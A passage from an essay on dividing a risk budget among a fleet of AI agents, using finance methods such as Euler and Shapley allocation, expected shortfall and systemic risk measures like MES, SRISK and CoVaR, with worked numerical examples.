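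For the caps to work, the fleet's loss must never exceed the sum of the agents' losses, though it can be lower. Interaction between agents can break this condition. In the earlier example, where k failures cause a loss of k² units, 20 agents with caps of 1 unit could lose 400 units in a day. Sometimes there is no individual loss to cap. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) describes robots carrying a shared load into an obstacle, a crash that is hard to attribute to any one of them. Its method divides the loss according to how strongly each robot's actions affected the outcome, but this calculation uses the movements of the whole team, so a controller that sees only one robot could not do it.

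If the fleet grows, the caps for new agents must come out of existing agents' caps. With a budget of 20 and a cap of 1 per agent, adding a twenty-first agent voids the guarantee. This is easy to overlook when agents can start other agents. A subagent's cap must come out of its parent's.

The condition on measurement is probably the hardest to meet. Caps protect against any dependence between agents, but not against a wrong estimate of a single agent's risk. In the fleet with the common shock, half of each agent's failures come from the shock. Tests that never reproduce it would give an ES of about 0.5 per agent, and the caps would then allow 39 agents instead of 20. If the shock caused all the failures, the same tests would give an ES of zero, and the caps would allow any number of agents.

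Better tests can narrow this gap. Shabadi and Alur's algorithm tests each agent on the outputs of the earlier agents in the chain, so it catches faults that separately chosen inputs might miss. Banerjee and Raju also allow for mistaken ratings. They require that the probability that a rating wrongly passes a part and the probability that the rating is over the threshold together fit within that part's share.

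*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) takes a similar precaution with aircraft. Its equations assume that the controls never reach their physical limits, so the planner sets aside part of the risk budget to cover the chance that they do. An operator of AI agents could hold back part of its budget for conditions that its tests missed, but it can't use those tests to work out how much.

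## The case for measuring joint risk and dividing it by the Euler rule

An operator that knows how its agents fail together does not have to plan for all of them failing at once. It can measure the expected shortfall (ES) of the whole fleet, compare it with the budget, and keep the diversification credit it would lose by capping each agent separately. It must then divide the fleet's ES among the agents, so that whoever runs each one can see how much of the budget it uses and whether its work justifies that share.

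Three arguments from finance lead to the Euler rule, which assigns each agent a share of joint risk based on its marginal effect on that risk. Tasche, in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (2007), looked for an allocation that would lead a bank to expand the right business units. Denault, in *Coherent allocation of risk capital* (2001), sought a fair way to share the benefit of diversification. Kalkbrener, in *An Axiomatic Approach to Capital Allocation* (2005), listed properties that an allocation should have and showed that at most one rule has them all. The assumptions behind these arguments suit a large loan book better than a fleet of agents with rare, large failures.

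### Why the charges add up

Let w_i be the activity of agent i, scaled so that w_i = 1 is its present level. If each agent's losses grow in proportion to its activity, the fleet's risk is a function of the activity levels:

f(w_1, …, w_n) = ρ(w_1L_1 + … + w_nL_n).

The Euler charge for agent i is

K_i = w_i × ∂f/∂w_i.

The charges sum to the joint risk because of Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. By positive homogeneity, scaling every activity by h scales the risk by h:

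f(hw_1, …, hw_n) = h f(w_1, …, w_n).

Differentiate both sides with respect to h, then set h = 1. The result is

w_1 ∂f/∂w_1 + … + w_n ∂f/∂w_n = f(w_1, …, w_n),

or K_1 + … + K_n = ρ(L) at present activity. The converse holds too: Tasche notes that, for a smooth risk function, the charges add up at every level of activity only if the function is homogeneous.

For ES, the charge at present activity is

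K_i = E[L_i | the fleet is in its worst 1 − α of cases].

This is the agent's average loss on the fleet's bad days, whatever it loses on its own bad days. To see why, imagine raising one agent's activity slightly. The fleet's average loss on its worst days rises by that agent's average loss on those days. A few days may enter or leave the worst group, but the days that swap places have almost the same fleet loss, so the swap doesn't affect the rate. (Applied to a whole banking system, this is essentially marginal expected shortfall, the measure that Acharya and colleagues use for banks.)

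For VaR, the charge is

K_i = E[L_i | L = VaR_α(L)],

the agent's average loss on days when the fleet loses exactly its VaR. Putting all the weight on one point can give perverse results. Holden describes two independent assets that each fail with probability 0.75%, the first losing 200 and the second 100. At the 99% level the pair's VaR is 100, the loss when only the second asset fails. The second asset therefore carries the whole charge, although the first is plainly more dangerous. If the second asset lost 201 instead of 100, its charge would drop to zero, so a developer could escape a charge by making an agent's failures more expensive.

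Holden advises using the same measure for the total risk and for the shares. In one of his examples, a bank that measures its total risk by VaR but divides it in proportion to ES contributions is misled about which asset to expand. If the budget is stated in ES, the operator can use ES for both.

### Two agents on one model, and a third on another

Suppose agents A and B share a model and each lose 100, always together, with probability 2%. Agent C uses a different model and independently loses 100 with probability 2%. All three fail with probability 0.04%, only A and B with probability 1.96%, and only C with probability 1.96%. At the 98% level, the worst cases are exactly those in which the shared model fails:

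ES = (0.04% × 300 + 1.96% × 200) / 2% = 202.

A and B lose 100 in every one of these cases, so the Euler charge for each is 100. C loses 100 in one fiftieth of them, so its charge is 2. The three agents would look identical if tested alone, with an ES of 100 each.

The main alternative, the Shapley rule, comes from cooperative game theory. It assigns each agent the risk it adds on joining the fleet, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. C adds 100 if it joins first and 2 if it joins second or third, so its share is 34.7. A and B get 83.7 each.

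| Rule | A | B | C | Joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, ES at 98% | 100 | 100 | 2 | 202 |
| Shapley, ES at 98% | 83.7 | 83.7 | 34.7 | 202 |
| Euler, ES at 97% | 66.7 | 66.7 | 34.7 | 168 |
| Shapley, ES at 97% | 61.3 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 168 |
| Euler, VaR at 97% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

If all the agents are added together in very small, proportional increments, the Shapley rule becomes the Aumann–Shapley rule. For a smooth, homogeneous risk measure, this gives the same charges as the Euler rule, as *Sharpening Shapley Allocation* (2025) explains.

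At the 98% level, the Shapley charges for A and C total 118.3, but a fleet of just those two would have an ES of 102. If they had separate owners, those owners would do better to leave and form their own pool. Under the Euler charges, no group would do better by leaving, and here no other division of the 202 total has that property. B and C would have an ES of 102 on their own, so A's charge must be at least 100. It can't be more than 100, because that is A's ES alone. The same reasoning fixes B's charge at 100 and leaves 2 for C.

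A's owner could still object that A is charged fifty times as much as C although it is no more dangerous on its own. The conflict is general. Csóka and Pintér (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Fair Risk Allocation*, proved that with coherent risk measures no rule can always satisfy two requirements. The first is that no group is charged more than its stand-alone risk. The second, strong monotonicity, is that an agent's charge never rises when it reduces both its own risk and the risk it adds to every group of others. Shapley always satisfies the second requirement but not always the first.

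The choice between the Euler and Shapley rules probably depends on who owns the agents. If owners are free to leave a shared pool, the charges need to make it worth staying. A single company doesn't have this problem and may prefer the Shapley rule, which always rewards a team for making its agent safer. But exact Shapley charges require the joint expected shortfall of every possible subset of agents, and a fleet of 100 has about 10^30 subsets.

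Lowering the level from 98% to 97% makes C's Euler charge jump from 2 to 34.7, though nothing about the agents has changed. The worst 3% of cases now has room for some of those in which only C fails. Those cases have a probability of 1.96%, and one percentage point of it fits. *A tale of two allocations* (2026) gives the general rule: count a lump of probability that straddles the level in proportion to the part inside. C's charge is then

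(0.04% + 1%) × 100 / 3% = 34.7.

This equals C's Shapley charge at 98% only by coincidence. Any rule that leaves no group better off alone would jump in the same way, because at 97%, too, the Euler charges are the only ones with that property. C's Shapley charge changes less, from 34.7 to 45.3. An operator could reduce the jump by budgeting for the average of ES at the two levels, which is still a coherent measure and gives C a charge of 18.3.

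In *The Marginal Cost of Risk, Risk Measures, and Capital Allocation*, Bauer and Zanjani (2011) object more broadly that Euler charges rest on an arbitrary choice of risk measure. They derive the cost of risk from the decisions of a profit-maximising institution with risk-averse counterparties. That approach could suit an insurer of AI agents, but it would help a regulator less, since a regulator has no profit to maximise and must choose a standard anyway.

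### What the uniqueness results assume

Tasche's argument concerns incentives. Suppose agent i has an expected profit of m_i, the fleet has m in total, and r_i is the rate ∂f/∂w_i. The fleet's return on risk is m/ρ(L). Raising agent i's activity by a small amount h changes it to approximately

(m + h m_i) / (ρ(L) + h r_i).

When r_i is positive, expanding agent i slightly is an improvement exactly when m_i/r_i exceeds m/ρ(L). Expanding the agents that earn more per unit of charge than the fleet average is therefore always right, whatever the profits, only if the charge is r_i. The proof requires a smooth risk function but not subadditivity, and it covers only small changes.

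Denault's version uses a stronger test of fairness. Agents can join a group with only part of their activity, and no such mixture should pay more than its stand-alone risk. If agent i pays r_i per unit of activity, this means

r_1v_1 + … + r_nv_n ≤ f(v_1, …, v_n)

for all activity levels v, with equality at the fleet's actual activity. The left side is a flat surface that lies on or below f and touches it at one known point. If f is smooth there, only the tangent surface fits, and its slopes are the partial derivatives. The fractions matter. If only whole agents could leave, there would often be many acceptable divisions, though the fleet of A, B and C happens to have just one.

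Kalkbrener's axioms include aggregation, which means that the charge for two merged agents is the sum of their separate charges, and diversification, which means that no agent is charged more than its stand-alone risk. *RiskTrace* (2026) lists continuity as his third condition. Kalkbrener proved that a rule satisfying his axioms exists only if the risk measure is subadditive and positively homogeneous, which excludes VaR, and that the rule is then unique. His framework also assumes that a charge depends only on the agent's own loss and the fleet's total loss, however the rest of the fleet is divided up.

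Denault also wanted symmetry, meaning that two agents get the same charge if they add the same risk to every group of the other agents, but the Euler rule doesn't provide it. Buch and Dorfleitner showed in *Coherent risk measures, coherent capital allocations, and the gradient allocation principle* that Euler charges are symmetric only if the risk measure is linear, and a linear measure gives no credit for diversification. For example, suppose one agent loses 200 with probability 1% and another independently loses 100 with probability 2%. Each has a stand-alone ES of 100 at the 98% level, and their joint ES is 151. If they are the whole fleet, symmetry requires a charge of 75.5 each. The Euler charges are 100 and 51, because some of the second agent's failures fall outside the fleet's worst 2% of cases.

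The smoothness assumption is the one most likely to fail for AI agents. It fails even for the earlier pair that independently lose 100 with probability 4% each. At the 95% level, the worst cases include some but not all of the days on which exactly one agent fails. If one agent grows slightly, its solo failures become the larger ones and all of them enter the worst 5%, so the fleet's ES rises at a rate of 80. If the agent shrinks slightly, its solo failures rank below the other agent's and only some of them enter the worst 5%, so ES falls at a rate of only 23.2. The agent therefore has no single marginal rate. Splitting the tied cases in proportion gives each agent 51.6, which is a sensible convention, but the uniqueness results no longer show that it is the only valid choice. Fleets of identical agents with fixed-size failures will often have ties like this. Losses that vary in size would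 remove most of them.

### From charges to limits

To turn charges into limits, the operator also needs to know what the agents' work is worth. Let V_i(w_i) be the value of agent i's work at activity w_i. The operator wants the largest total value for which f(w_1, …, w_n) ≤ B. The standard method subtracts a penalty λ for each unit of risk above the budget:

V_1(w_1) + … + V_n(w_n) − λ[f(w_1, …, w_n) − B].

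Setting the derivative with respect to w_i to zero gives

V_i′(w_i) = λ × ∂f/∂w_i.

Each agent should expand its activity until the value of a little more work equals the price of the risk it adds. The multiplier λ is the price of risk, the value the fleet would gain from one more unit of budget, so agent i pays λ times its Euler charge. The operator can announce the price and the Euler rates and let each agent's owner choose its activity, much as Ono and Williams's planner sells shares of a failure probability. In their scheme, though, a unit of risk has the same price whoever takes it and whatever the other agents do, while an Euler rate also depends on how the agent's losses coincide with those of the other agents.

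Suppose full activity is worth 30 for A, 20 for B and 5 for C, with value proportional to activity and a budget of 152 at the 98% level. The best plan runs A and C in full and B at half, for a value of 45. B produces 20 of value and adds 100 of risk per unit of activity, so an extra unit of budget is worth 0.2. At that rate, the 100 units of budget A uses are worth 20, less than the 30 it produces, and the 2 units C uses are worth 0.4, less than the 5 it produces. C produces the least value per unit of activity, but the operator should run it in full because it uses so little of the budget. With stand-alone caps that sum to 152, the best plan would run A in full, B at 52% and C not at all, for a value of 40.4.

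The price alone would leave B's owner indifferent between any two levels of activity, so the operator has to state the limit of one half. If returns diminished as activity grew, the price could settle each agent's activity without a stated limit. Since ES is convex in the activities, any plan that meets these conditions is the best available, provided that returns never increase with activity. *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints* (2026) extends the pricing approach to trading plans that adjust over time. It proves strong duality, meaning that the priced problem and the budgeted problem have the same optimal value, under a condition that amounts to some plan leaving part of the budget unspent. The proof relies on a formula that turns ES into a simpler minimisation:

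ES_α(L) = the minimum over η of η + E[max(L − η, 0)] / (1 − α).

Here η is only a threshold that the calculation adjusts, and at the minimum it equals VaR.

An operator that knows what each agent's work is worth could solve this problem centrally and set the limits without charging anyone. Charges become useful when one group knows what the work is worth and another monitors the fleet.

The usual computation of the threshold formula adds one variable for each simulated day, which becomes slow. Seshadri, Dzieciol and colleagues (2026), in *Euler Cutting Planes for Fractional CVaR Programming*, avoid the extra variables. If k simulated days make up the tail, then ES ≤ B means that the fleet's average loss over every possible set of k days is at most B. Each set gives one linear inequality, and its coefficients are the agents' average losses on those days, which are the Euler rates for that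 tail. The number of sets is astronomical, but only a few of them matter. The algorithm works in rounds:

1. Solve the problem with the inequalities found so far.
2. Rank the simulated days under the resulting plan.
3. If the k worst days have changed, add their inequality and repeat. Otherwise stop.

In the example with A, B and C, the single inequality 100w_A + 100w_B + 2w_C ≤ 152 is enough. The algorithm mainly maximises reward per unit of added ES, and an absolute budget adds one inequality per round. In tests with 10,000 scenarios and up to 128 decisions, it needed fewer than ten rounds. Overall, it ran roughly 20 to 100 times faster than the standard method.

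Seshadri and colleagues also applied it to a specialty insurer's windstorm business, which had an ES of about $196 million at the 99% level. The insurer could take a share of between 1% and 10% in each of three new policies. At their actual size, the policies did not change which 100 of the 10,000 simulated years were worst, so their rates stayed constant and the best plan took the maximum share of the largest policy. When the researchers multiplied the policies' losses by 20, the worst years changed and the best share fell to about 3%. An operator of AI agents should likewise expect that a rate calculated while an agent is small can be far too low once the agent is large enough to cause the fleet's bad days itself.

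### Charges that move when other agents change

C's charge of 2 depends on a shared failure of A and B causing a larger loss than a failure of C. If the owners of A and B cut those agents' activity to just over half, a shared failure causes a loss of slightly more than 100, and C's charge is still 2. If they cut it to just under half, a failure of C becomes the larger loss, and C's charge jumps to 100. The fleet's ES stays near 102 in both cases, so C's owner is charged far more only because two other agents became slightly safer. Boonen (2018), in *Static and Dynamic Risk Capital Allocations With the Euler Rule*, identifies this lack of continuity as a general feature of the rule.

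*An impossibility theorem on capital allocation* (Guan, Tsanakas and Wang, 2023) reports that insurance practitioners were reluctant to use Euler allocation, and that one reason they gave was that charges move for reasons outside a manager's control. The paper's theorem shows that there is little room to avoid this problem. Suppose that one agent's charge never changes when others scale down, and that the charges always sum to the fleet's risk. If all the other agents shrink towards zero, the remaining agent's charge stays the same, so it must equal that agent's stand-alone risk. This applies to every agent, so joint risk always equals the sum of the stand-alone risks. The only standard risk measure with that property is the expected loss, which doesn't show how bad the bad days are. With a subadditive measure, much the same result follows from the weaker condition that one agent's reduction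 never raises another's charge.

Defenders of the Euler rule can reply that C's new charge is accurate because C has become the fleet's largest exposure, and that the operator needs to know this to decide what to cut next. A sudden change is still hard to plan around, and Holden suggests a partial remedy for commitments that last longer than one period. The operator estimates how the rest of the portfolio may change and uses the average expected charge over the commitment. If the forecast is wrong, the charges in force won't match the fleet's current risk, so the operator must keep checking the total.

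Bank rules dampen the movement in another way. *Capital Allocation Under the Fundamental Review of Trading Book* (Li and Xing, 2019) studies a capital requirement that averages the risk of the whole portfolio with the sum of separate figures for five categories, such as interest rates and shares. In the paper's simulations, this made the allocations more stable and reduced the negative charges that the Euler rule gives to positions that offset losses elsewhere. An operator could treat each foundation model as a category. C's charge would then be the average of 2 and 100, or 51, and could rise no higher than 100 when A and B shrank. The operator would lose half of the diversification credit, since the fleet's requirement would be 251 instead of 202.

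### Few bad days to count

Operators will usually estimate charges by simulation, and only the simulated days in the tail affect the estimate. At the 98% level, that is 200 days out of 10,000. In the three-agent fleet, the shared model fails on 200 days on average, with a standard deviation of 14. If it fails on only 186, the other 14 tail days are ones on which C alone fails, and they add 7 to C's estimated charge. C's true charge is 2, but over many 10,000-day simulations the estimate averages about 4.8, with a standard deviation of about 4.2. With a million days, the average falls to about 2.3 and the standard deviation to about 0.4.

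The joint ES is much easier to estimate. With 186 shared failures, the estimate is about 195 instead of 202, an error of roughly 3%. The operator can therefore tell whether the fleet is within budget long before it can tell how much of the budget C uses.

Boonen found that measurement error makes Euler charges very volatile under VaR and less so under ES. He recommends fitting a known distribution to the data first and calculating the charges from that. This reduces noise, but the charges are then only as accurate as the fitted distribution is about joint failures, and whether anyone can estimate those is a separate question. Tasche points to importance sampling, which simulates bad days more often than they occur and reduces their weight to compensate. In the example, the operator could simulate only days on which the shared model fails. Ten thousand of these would include about 200 on which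 C fails too, enough to estimate C's charge to within about 0.14. But the operator has to know beforehand which failures cause the fleet's worst days, so the simulation would miss a new kind of shared fault.

### Losses that do not scale with activity

The proof that the charges add up to the joint risk assumes that doubling every agent's activity doubles the fleet's risk. The risk may instead more than double if trading agents move prices against one another, or less than double if the agents take on twice as many independent tasks. If scaling all activity by h multiplies risk by h^τ, the charges sum to τ times the joint risk, by Euler's theorem. The operator would then collect twice the joint risk when τ = 2 and half of it when τ = ½.

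The Aumann–Shapley rule restores the total. It averages each agent's rate over all sizes of the fleet from zero up to the present one:

K_i = w_i × ∫ ∂f/∂w_i(tw_1, …, tw_n) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

Without homogeneity, these charges still sum to the joint risk, provided that an idle fleet has no risk and f is smooth enough, but they no longer equal the risk added by a little more activity now. *RiskTrace* makes the same point about financial rules that are not homogeneous or that jump at thresholds, where charges can sum exactly to the total and still misstate marginal effects. For setting limits, the marginal rate matters more. The price-of-risk condition uses only derivatives, so it remains valid when the charges don't sum to the budget, as long as the operator checks the total directly. If risk grows less than proportionally, however, f may not be convex, and a plan can satisfy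 the condition without being the best one.

Some agents can't be scaled. For example, an agent either has permission to move company funds or it doesn't. For such an agent, the useful figure is how much budget the operator would free by switching it off. Tasche reports that, for a smooth, subadditive and homogeneous measure, this amount is never more than the agent's Euler charge. It can be much less. Each of the two independent agents that fail 4% of the time has a charge of 51.6 when the operator splits ties evenly. Switching one of them off lowers joint ES from 103.2 to 80, which frees only 23.2.

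## The case for charging each agent's part in a system-wide crisis

The Euler rule divides risk among agents, but it gives their owners no reason to care about harm to anyone outside the fleet. Economists saw a similar gap in banking after the 2008 crisis. A bank's owners can lose no more than they invested, so they have little reason to care what happens to other businesses when the whole banking system runs short of money to lend. Acharya and colleagues proposed charging each bank in advance for its expected part in such a crisis.

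### A price for harm to outsiders

Their simplest measure is marginal expected shortfall (MES), a bank's average loss on the banking system's worst days:

MES_i = E[L_i | the system is in its worst 1 − α of cases].

This is the Euler charge for ES applied to banks, so the charges sum to the system's ES.

MES doesn't show whether a bank can absorb its loss. That depends on its capital, the money its owners have put in, which absorbs losses before lenders lose anything. Let q_i be bank i's capital at the end of the period and a_i its assets, and let Q and A be the totals across all banks. In Acharya and colleagues' model, a crisis occurs when Q falls below a fraction z of A, and outsiders then lose s for every unit of the shortfall. A bank that fails while the rest of the system has plenty of capital does outsiders no such harm. Their example is Barings. When it failed in 1995, the Dutch bank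 ING took it over with little government involvement. Acharya and colleagues contrast this with the failure of Lehman Brothers in 2008.

A bank's systemic expected shortfall (SES) is the amount by which it falls short of its own required capital, on average, in a crisis:

SES_i = E[z a_i − q_i | Q < zA].

These shortfalls sum to the system's expected shortfall of capital in a crisis. Acharya and colleagues prove that the best tax on bank i includes the term

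(s/c) × P(Q < zA) × SES_i,

where c is the cost of raising capital. A second term covers expected losses on debt that the government guarantees, and depends only on the bank's own risk. The regulator does not need to know the banks' investment opportunities, but it does have to estimate the probability of a crisis, each bank's shortfall in one, and the damage s.

For agents, suppose each owner sets aside a reserve t_i, and the reserves sum to T. Outsiders suffer s for each unit by which the fleet's loss L exceeds T, so their expected harm is s × E[max(L − T, 0)]. A little more activity by agent i adds to this harm only on days when L exceeds T, and a little more reserve reduces it only on those same days. With the cost of reserves left aside, the charge is

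s × P(L > T) × E[L_i − t_i | L > T].

The charges sum to the expected harm. In the earlier fleet of 100 agents with a 0.5% common shock, suppose each owner reserves 0.1 units and s is 2. Nearly all losses above the total reserve of 10 units occur when the shock makes every agent fail, so each owner pays 2 × 0.5% × (1 − 0.1) = 0.009 units a day. If the agents failed independently at the same 1% rate, losses would exceed 10 units on fewer than one day in 100 million, and the charge would be practically zero.

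The charge also rewards independence. If an owner moves one agent to an unrelated model where it still fails 1% of the time, that agent loses only 0.01 on average when the shock hits the others. This is less than its reserve of 0.1, so the formula gives a rebate of 0.0009. The rebate makes sense only if the unused part of that reserve can cover other agents' losses.

A fee alone does not limit risk, because an owner whose agent earns enough will pay it and keep running the agent. A regulator with a fixed risk budget would have to raise the fee until the fleet's risk fit within the budget, or require larger reserves. Pedersen (2018) lists capital requirements, a fee and compulsory insurance as ways to give banks the right incentives.

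### Estimating a shortfall before it happens

A regulator needs the charge before a crisis, when the data contain only moderately bad days. Acharya and colleagues bridge the gap by assuming that extreme losses follow a power law, in which large losses become rarer at a steady rate set by an exponent ζ. A bank's SES, as a fraction of its initial capital, is then its initial shortfall plus k times its MES, plus an adjustment mainly for the costs of financial distress. The multiplier is

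k = (5% / P(crisis))^(1/ζ).

If a crisis is expected on one trading day in ten years and the exponent is 3, k is about 5. The adjustment is harder to estimate because the costs of distress hardly appear on ordinary bad days.

A bank's leverage, the ratio of its assets to its capital, reveals much about its initial shortfall. In June 2007 the investment bank Bear Stearns ranked third among large American financial firms by MES and first by leverage, at nearly 26 to 1. It was the first of the major firms to effectively fail. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac ranked high on leverage but lower on MES, and the government took both over.

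Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, combine leverage and market losses in a measure that a regulator can calculate without having observed a crisis. It is the capital a firm would be expected to lack if the stock market fell by more than 10% over a month:

SRISK_i = 8% × D_i − 92% × M_i × (1 − LRMES_i).

Here D_i is the firm's debt, M_i is the market value of its shares, and LRMES_i is the fraction of that value it is expected to lose in such a fall. The 8% is the share of its assets that a prudent firm should hold as capital. NYU Stern, which publishes SRISK rankings, uses 5.5% for European firms because of differences in accounting. A firm with debt of 90 and shares worth 10 has a capital surplus of 2 in normal times. If its shares are expected to lose half their value in such a fall, its SRISK is 2.6.

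Brownlees and Engle calculate the system's total by adding the positive figures and ignoring firms with a surplus, since a healthy firm's spare capital is unlikely to reach a failing one during a crisis. The charges therefore sum to the total by definition. Unlike the system's ES, this total isn't a separate measure of joint risk. For agents with separate owners, ignoring surpluses would remove the rebate in the example above.

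The rule still lets good outcomes offset bad ones within a single firm. A firm that is equally likely to have a shortfall of 10 or a surplus of 10 in a crisis has an SRISK of zero, but its average shortfall is 5 if surpluses count as zero. An article in FEDS Notes (2020), a Federal Reserve series, concludes that SRISK is generally too low and proposes a version that defines the shortfall differently.

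### CoVaR reverses the condition

MES starts from a bad day for the system and measures each member's loss. Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, start from a bad day for one member and measure the system's risk. CoVaR is the system's VaR given the state of member i, and its difference form compares distress with normal conditions:

ΔCoVaR_i = VaR_α(L | L_i = VaR_α(L_i)) − VaR_α(L | L_i = its median).

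They also define an exposure version, which conditions on the state of the system, as MES does. The table shows all three measures at the 99% level for the earlier agents A, B and C. A and B share a model and fail together 2% of the time, while C fails independently 2% of the time. Each failure causes a loss of 100.

| Measure | Condition | A | B | C | Sum | Fleet's joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
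| MES | Fleet in its worst 1% of cases | 100 | 100 | 4 | 204 | ES of 204 |
| ΔCoVaR | Agent at its own VaR | 200 | 200 | 100 | 500 | VaR of 200 |
| Exposure ΔCoVaR | Fleet at its VaR | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 | VaR of 200 |

A's ΔCoVaR includes B's loss and B's includes A's, so the 200 that they lose together is counted twice. Adrian and Brunnermeier intend this. If a large bank splits into ten identical small ones, each keeps the ΔCoVaR of the original, and a regulator can see that the small banks are dangerous "as a herd". ΔCoVaR is therefore useful for spotting shared risk but not for dividing a budget. Weighting each figure by the member's size, as their dollar version does, doesn't make the figures sum to the joint risk. For 100 equal, independent agents with normally distributed losses, the weighted figures sum to a tenth of the fleet's VaR, measured from the mean loss.

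Adrian and Brunnermeier themselves advise against using ΔCoVaR to set taxes. They describe it as a statistical measure that can't separate a member's effect on the system from a shock that hits both. But they also fairly object that MES measures who suffers in a crisis rather than who causes it. For example, a venture capital firm might do badly in every crisis without causing any of them.

The objection is weaker for agents if the operator accurately records which agent caused the harm. A bank's loss is what the bank suffers, while an agent's loss is defined here as the harm it causes. If one agent corrupts a database and ten others then place bad orders, the operator can record all the harm against the first agent, and MES will charge that agent. If the operator instead records the harm against the ten agents that placed the orders, MES will wrongly charge them.

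### Adding capital before or after the losses combine

All these measures treat the system's loss as a sum or an average. Biagini, Fouque and colleagues (2015), in *A Unified Approach to Systemic Risk Measures via Acceptance Sets*, doubt that this suits a group of separate institutions, where one member's profit doesn't pay for another's loss. They add that if a sum were suitable, measuring each institution's risk separately would already be prudent enough, for the same reason that caps can safely sum to the budget.

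A more general measure first combines the losses with an aggregation function Λ and then applies an ordinary risk measure η to the result:

ρ(L_1, …, L_n) = η(Λ(L_1, …, L_n)).

Λ could be the sum, or it could include the way losses spread. Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi devised a version of the second kind for banks that owe one another money. Adapted to agents, it takes the smallest non-negative numbers y_i for which

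y_i ≥ L_i + π_1i y_1 + … + π_ni y_n,

and adds them up. Here π_ji is the further harm at agent i that each unit of uncovered harm at agent j causes.

Suppose three agents pass work around a ring, and uncovered harm at one causes half as much new harm at the next. One of them, nobody knows which in advance, makes a mistake that costs 100. The total harm is 100 + 50 + 25 + … = 200. How much money it takes to deal with this depends on when the money arrives:

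- A fund that pays for all the damage afterwards needs 200.
- Fixed reserves that stop the harm at its source need 100 for each agent, or 300 in total, because any of the three could fail.
- A shared pool that goes at once to whichever agent fails needs only 100.

The fund adds capital after the losses combine. Biagini and colleagues point out that a regulator who can step in early may care more about how much capital is needed beforehand, when it can still stop losses from spreading. Their main innovation is a shared pool with a total fixed today and divided according to what happens later. They compare it to a lender of last resort. If money can move freely between members, the natural way to combine their losses is again to add them up. A company that owns all its agents therefore has a better reason to use the plain sum than a regulator overseeing fifty owners.

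Someone still has to pay for the pool. In Biagini, Fouque and colleagues (2019), in *On Fairness of Systemic Risk Measures*, each member's charge is the expected value of what it would receive:

charge_i = E_{Q_i}[Y_i].

Y_i is the member's random payment from the pool, and Q_i is a set of adjusted probabilities produced by the same optimisation as the payments. The charges sum to the size of the pool, so if the three agents in the ring are alike, each owner pays a third of 100. Clearing houses, which guarantee trades between their members, already have default funds of this kind. A pool for AI agents would have to work much faster, since it saves money only if help arrives before the harm reaches the next agent.

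### How well the measures work for banks

Charging by contribution requires estimates good enough to tell one bank from another. In *Can We Prove a Bank Guilty of Creating Systemic Risk?*, Danielsson, James and colleagues (2015) tested this with daily share returns for the 200 largest American financial firms from 1974 to 2012. They assumed that MES and ΔCoVaR were perfect measures and examined only the errors caused by limited data. For each year, they resampled the previous five years of returns 1,000 times and ranked the firms each time. They counted a firm as reliably identified if it came in the top tenth in at least 90% of the rankings. On average, the number of firms reliably identified was 39% of the number in the top tenth using MES, and 6% using ΔCoVaR.

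They compared these figures with the reliability a regulator would need for targeted capital requirements to beat high requirements for every bank:

(χ − κ) / (χ − ψκ).

Here χ is the expected yearly cost of crises, κ is the cost of high capital for all banks, and ψ is the share of banks that are risky. With χ at 2.64% of national output, κ at 0.72% and ψ at 10%, the regulator needs a reliability of 75%. The required reliability depends heavily on χ. If crises did no lasting damage, χ would be 0.8% and the requirement would drop to about 11%, which MES would meet. Danielsson and colleagues think it rash to assume no lasting damage after 2008, and they seem right. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2012) concluded in an earlier paper, *Dealing with systematic risk when we measure it badly*, that a regulator with poor measurements does better with a simple limit on leverage.

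This is strong evidence against naming particular banks as dangerous. It is weaker evidence against a graduated fee, because charging a fee doesn't require proof beyond reasonable doubt that a bank is in the top tenth. If the errors average out over the years, a bank pays roughly the right amount overall. But a noisy fee is a poor guide for an owner deciding what to change this year.

The choice of measure also affects which firms rank as riskiest. Benoit, Colletaz and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Systemic Risk Measures*, studied large American financial institutions from 2000 to 2010 and found that on most days no firm ranked in the top ten on all three measures. Rankings by MES closely followed beta, rankings by SRISK followed the size of a firm's liabilities, and ΔCoVaR was strongly correlated with a firm's own VaR. Some disagreement is expected, since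 SRISK grows with a firm's size and MES does not. The link with beta is a bigger problem for MES, because Benoit and colleagues prove that MES equals beta times the market's ES if correlation captures all the dependence between a firm and the market. MES adds information beyond beta only when extreme losses behave differently from ordinary ones, as Acharya and colleagues' results for 2007–2009 suggest they did.

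Löffler and Raupach (2015), in *Pitfalls in the use of systemic risk measures*, set estimation error aside and looked for bad incentives. With normally distributed returns, ΔCoVaR is proportional to

cov(R_S, R_i) / σ(R_i),

where R_i is the bank's return and R_S is the system's. Suppose a bank makes up 1% of the system, all banks are equally exposed to a common factor with a standard deviation of 1, and this bank's independent risk also has a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is 0.71. If the bank doubles its independent risk, the system becomes slightly riskier, but the ratio falls to 0.47. Under a charge based on ΔCoVaR, an owner could pay less by making an agent more erratic. MES divides by the system's standard deviation instead, so it avoids this particular trap for a small member. All the measures can mislead when one bank is a large part of the system, and a bank's change in risk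 can raise its competitors' scores by more than its own.

Contagion makes the scores even harder to interpret. Löffler and Raupach found that ΔCoVaR tends to give low scores to banks that infect others, while some other measures do the opposite. They don't claim the infectious bank should always score higher, since protecting the banks it might infect could be cheaper.

The defenders' best evidence is that the measures predicted some of what happened. Brownlees and Engle found that SRISK calculated before the crisis helped predict which firms would receive capital from the Federal Reserve, even after they allowed for size and other measures of capital shortfall. SRISK's top contributors in early 2005 already included Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers. Adrian and Brunnermeier report that their forecast from the end of 2006 would have predicted over a third of the ΔCoVaR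 that followed, although this shows only that the measure can predict its own later values. *Backtesting Marginal Expected Shortfall and Related Systemic Risk Measures* (Banulescu-Radu, Hurlin and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to check such forecasts against outcomes. This evidence doesn't refute Danielsson and colleagues, because a measure can be informative about a group of banks and still be too noisy to rank them individually.

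### Agents without a share price

Bank regulators at least have share prices, which move every day, even when nothing fails, and reflect what investors expect. Five years of trading contain about 63 days in the market's worst 5%, and every listed bank has a return for each of them. An AI agent has no share price, and its owner's share price also reflects the rest of the owner's business. An agent that fails on 1% of days leaves a record that is almost all zeros.

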